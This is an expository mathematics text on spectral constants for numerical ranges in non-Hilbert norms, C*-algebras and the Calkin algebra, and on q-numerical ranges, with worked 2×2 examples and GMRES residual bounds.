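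Even an operator that satisfies von Neumann's inequality may have no finite constant on V(T). In *Spectral constants for algebraic numerical ranges*, Kania (2026) combined the block (0 1; 0 0) on the Euclidean plane with ½L, where L is the left shift on sequences in the 3-norm. The norm of the combined operator T is the larger of the two blocks' norms. T satisfies von Neumann's inequality, so ‖p(T)‖ is at most the maximum of |p| on the unit disk for every polynomial p. But V(T) is the disk of radius ½. If p(z) = f(2z), then the maximum of |p| on V(T) equals the maximum of |f| on the unit disk, and p(½L) = f(L). When f ranges over the Rudin–Shapiro polynomials, the ratio of ‖f(L)‖ to that maximum is unbounded, so no finite constant works.

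### Where the Hilbert-space proof fails

The 2026 proofs start from the positivity of the double-layer kernel. That positivity depends on X⁻¹ having positive real part whenever X does, and this implication is false in the 1-norm.

For the 3×3 Jordan block J, the point σ = 1 is on the boundary of V(J), and the outward normal there is 1. The matrix X = I − J has V(X) equal to the disk of radius 1 around 1, which lies in the right half-plane. Its inverse is I + J + J², whose last column, (1, 1, 1), gives the disk of radius 2 around 1. V(X⁻¹) therefore contains −1, which is outside the right half-plane.

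The Hilbert-space argument uses adjoints to rule this out. On a general Banach space, the adjoint of the resolvent acts on the dual space, so one cannot add it to the resolvent to form a kernel. A matrix still has a conjugate transpose, but the two may have different 1-norms. Without positive weights that add up to a multiple of I, there is no bound for the average Φ(f), so the perturbation lemma cannot be applied. OpenAI's two proofs of the complete inequality do not carry over either because, as Putinar and Tsikalas point out, both use the same positivity.

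The resolvent bound 1/dist(z, V(T)) holds in every norm, so the Cauchy integral gives a constant for a region larger than V(T). Blazhko and colleagues enlarge V(T) by ε times its diameter and obtain the constant 1 + 1/(2ε), which is 2 when ε = 1/2. The 2026 theorem does not affect this bound.

### Matrices of a fixed size

For 2×2 matrices in the 1-norm, Blazhko and colleagues showed that the best constant is between 1.1 and 13. Kania raised the lower bound to 3 and proved an upper bound of 4.55, which holds for every norm on 2×2 matrices that makes them a Banach algebra.

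The lower bound comes from P = (1 1; 0 0). Since P² = P,

p(P) = (p(1) p(1)−p(0); 0 p(0)),

and the second column has sum |p(1) − p(0)| + |p(0)|. This is at most 3 if |p| ≤ 1 on the unit disk. It comes arbitrarily close to 3 for functions with p(1) = 1 and p(0) near −1, such as (z − r)/(1 − rz) with r close to 1. In the spectral norm, Crouzeix's formula for 2×2 matrices gives the constant 1.89 for the same matrix.

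For the upper bound, shift and scale a matrix with two different eigenvalues so that it becomes a matrix U with U² = I. Then p(U) = αI + βU, where α is half the sum of p(1) and p(−1), and β is half their difference. If |p| ≤ 1 on V(U), then |α|² + |β|² ≤ 1, and so

‖p(U)‖ ≤ |α| + |β|·‖U‖ ≤ √(1 + ‖U‖²).

This is good enough if ‖U‖ is at most 2e − 1, or about 4.44. Kania shows that if ‖U‖ is larger, V(U) contains the disk of radius r = ‖U‖/(2e − 1) around 0. A function bounded by 1 on such a large disk cannot take very different values at 1 and −1, so the condition improves to |α|² + r²|β|² ≤ 1. Both cases give the bound √(1 + (2e − 1)²), which is just under 4.55. A double eigenvalue gives a smaller bound.

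Kania proved that n×n matrices have a finite constant that depends only on n, not on the norm. This constant is at least 2n − 1 for n ≥ 2, but the proof's upper bounds grow much faster. None of these results uses the theorem of July 2026.

The theorem improves bounds obtained by converting between norms. An n×n matrix has ‖B‖₁ ≤ √n·‖B‖, so ‖p(A)‖₁ is at most 2√n times the maximum of |p| on W(A). The previous factor was (1 + √2)√n. If W(A) is hard to compute, one can use a larger region mentioned by Blazhko and colleagues, the convex hull of disks centered at the diagonal entries. Each disk's radius is half the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in the same row and column. This hull contains W(A), so it is a 2-spectral set in the spectral norm and has the constant 2√n in the 1-norm.

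### The Calkin algebra

The theorem applies fully to C*-algebras, which one can represent as norm-closed algebras of Hilbert-space operators that contain the adjoint of each element. An example is the Calkin algebra, in which two operators on an infinite-dimensional, separable Hilbert space count as equal if their difference is compact (a norm limit of finite-rank operators). The norm of T in this algebra is the infimum of ‖T + K‖ over all compact K.

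Blazhko and colleagues proved that the best constant for the Calkin algebra equals Crouzeix's constant. It is at most Crouzeix's constant because the algebra is a C*-algebra, and at least that large because the algebra contains a copy of every matrix A. The copy comes from repeating A infinitely often along the diagonal, which gives an operator whose norm cannot be reduced by adding a compact operator. The constant was therefore known to lie between 2 and 1 + √2, and it has been known to be 2 since July 2026.

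The numerical range in the Calkin algebra is the intersection of the closures of W(T + K) over all compact K. A single diagonal block like (0.9 100; 0 0.8) can enlarge W(T) to nearly a disk of radius 50 but has no effect on the intersection. But the inequality in this algebra bounds p(T) only up to a compact operator.

Kania extended the comparison to all C*-algebras. If the algebra is commutative, all its elements are normal and the constant is 1. Otherwise it contains some x ≠ 0 with x² = 0. The largest absolute value on V(x) is then ‖x‖/2, so the constant is at least 2, and by the new theorem it is exactly 2. For 1 < p < ∞ with p ≠ 2, the analogue of the Calkin algebra for sequences in the p-norm again has no finite constant, because of the shift.

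### The q-numerical range

Now keep the Euclidean norm and change the set. For 0 < q ≤ 1, the q-numerical range of a square matrix A uses two vectors at a fixed angle:

W_q(A) = all numbers y*Ax with ‖x‖ = ‖y‖ = 1 and y*x = q.

For q = 1 the vectors coincide, and W₁(A) = W(A). For smaller q, W_q(A) can miss eigenvalues. For example, W_q(I) contains only q. One therefore uses the scaled set Ω_q(A) = W_q(A)/q. If y = qx + √(1 − q²)·z with z perpendicular to x, then

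y*Ax/q = x*Ax + (√(1 − q²)/q)·z*Ax.

The second term depends on the part of Ax that is perpendicular to x. Ω_q(A) is convex, contains W(A), and grows as q decreases.

In the March 2026 version of their paper, O'Loughlin and Rani (2026), in *q-Numerical Ranges and Spectral Sets*, conjectured that Ω_q(A) is a K_q-spectral set for every matrix, where

K_q = max(1, 2q/(1 + √(1 − q²))).

The case q = 1 is Crouzeix's conjecture. For q ≤ 4/5 the constant is 1, as in von Neumann's inequality. Jin proved the general conjecture in an updated version of his preprint. *Sharp spectral constants for scaled q-numerical ranges* (Aouichaoui and O'Loughlin, August 2026) proves it independently by deriving it from the theorem for W(A).

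Their proof uses changes of basis. Let γ = (1 + √(1 − q²))/q. They show that Ω_q(A) is the union of the numerical ranges W(S⁻¹AS) over all S with condition number at most γ. Now suppose that the best constant c for A on Ω_q(A) is greater than 1. Some f with |f| ≤ 1 on this set attains it, so f(A)x = cy for unit vectors x and y, and these vectors are perpendicular. Choose S to multiply x by √γ and y by 1/√γ, and to leave everything perpendicular to both unchanged. For B = S⁻¹AS one gets

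f(B)x = γc·y.

Since W(B) lies in Ω_q(A), Crouzeix's inequality gives γc ≤ 2. Hence c ≤ 2/γ, which is the second expression in K_q.

With the constant 1 + √2 instead of 2, the same argument gives c ≤ (1 + √2)/γ, which guarantees the constant 1 only for q ≤ 1/√2. The 2026 theorem raises this limit to 4/5.

The argument also works for matrix-valued functions. The pieces of the two extremal vectors then span perpendicular subspaces, as in the proof for 3×3 matrices, and S can stretch one subspace and shrink the other. For matrices, the complete Crouzeix inequality therefore gives the constant K_q for matrix-valued functions of every size. On infinite-dimensional spaces, *Dilation Theory for Scaled q-Numerical Ranges* (Kaunisto, O'Loughlin and Virtanen, 2026) proves the matrix-valued version when Ω_q(A) is a disk, without using the new theorem. The proof extends Berger's dilation theorem by showing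 that if Ω_q(A) lies in the unit disk, then A belongs to the class C_ρ with ρ = K_q.

### A 2×2 comparison

For A = (0 2; 0 0), Ω_q(A) is the disk of radius γ around 0. As q falls from 1 to 4/5, the disk grows from W(A), with constant 2, to von Neumann's disk of radius ‖A‖ = 2, with constant 1. For every q in this range, K_q times the radius equals ‖A‖, so K_q is the best possible constant.

For other functions, a value of q between the two can do better than either end. At c = 3, the old bounds for f(z) = 1/(c − z) were equal:

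| q | Radius of Ω_q(A) | Constant K_q | Bound on ‖(3I − A)⁻¹‖ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 12/13 | 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.89 |
| 4/5 | 2 | 1 | 1.00 |

The true norm is 0.46.

### Constants for a single matrix

O'Loughlin and Rani's paper also has bounds that depend on the matrix, which they derive by refining the argument for 1 + √2. Let λ(σ) be the smallest eigenvalue of the double-layer kernel at a boundary point σ of a convex region, and let u = 1 − ½∫λ ds. If the region contains W(A), then u ≤ 1. Leaving out a further refinement, they show that the region has the constant

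max(1, u + √(u² + a)).

Here a is the number between 0 and 1 in the older bound 1 + √(1 + a) for a fixed shape. That bound is the case u = 1. For Ω_q(A) with q < 1, u has an upper bound in terms of q, the curvature of the boundary and a measure of how far A is from normal.

This formula is still useful after the new theorem. Crouzeix and Greenbaum's 2026 constant for the same data, 1 + √u, is smaller when u is close to 1, but the older formula gives a smaller constant when u is below about 0.61, even with a = 1. On von Neumann's disk, a is 0 and u is at most ½, so the older formula gives the correct constant, 1, while the newer constant is too large.

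### The GMRES bound

O'Loughlin and Rani apply the proved conjecture to GMRES. For every q, the relative residual after k steps satisfies

‖r_k‖/‖r₀‖ ≤ K_q · min over p of max |p(z)|, with z in Ω_q(A), deg p ≤ k and p(0) = 1.

O'Loughlin and Rani use the example A = (3 1; 0 5). For the values of q in the table, Ω_q(A) is an ellipse centred at 4 with its long axis on the real line. The best linear polynomial is 1 − z/4, and its maximum modulus on the ellipse is a quarter of the long semi-axis. They compare q = 1 with q = √3/2, but q = 4/5 gives the lowest bound for the first step.

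| q | Long semi-axis | K_q | Bound after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.118 | 2 | 0.559 |
| √3/2 | 1.580 | 1.155 | 0.456 |
| 4/5 | 1.773 | 1 | 0.443 |

For the worst starting residual, the actual factor is 0.394. With 1 + √2 in place of 2, the best choice of q would have given a bound of 0.520.

The q-numerical range loses its advantage by the second step. On Ω_q(A) with q = 4/5, every polynomial of degree 2 with p(0) = 1 has a maximum of at least 0.169, whereas W(A) gives a bound of 0.097, including the constant 2. GMRES has solved a 2×2 system by then, but the same figures apply to larger matrices with the same two ellipses. The constant enters the bound only once, while a larger region slows convergence at every step. When W(A) contains 0, so does Ω_q(A), and the q-numerical range does not help.
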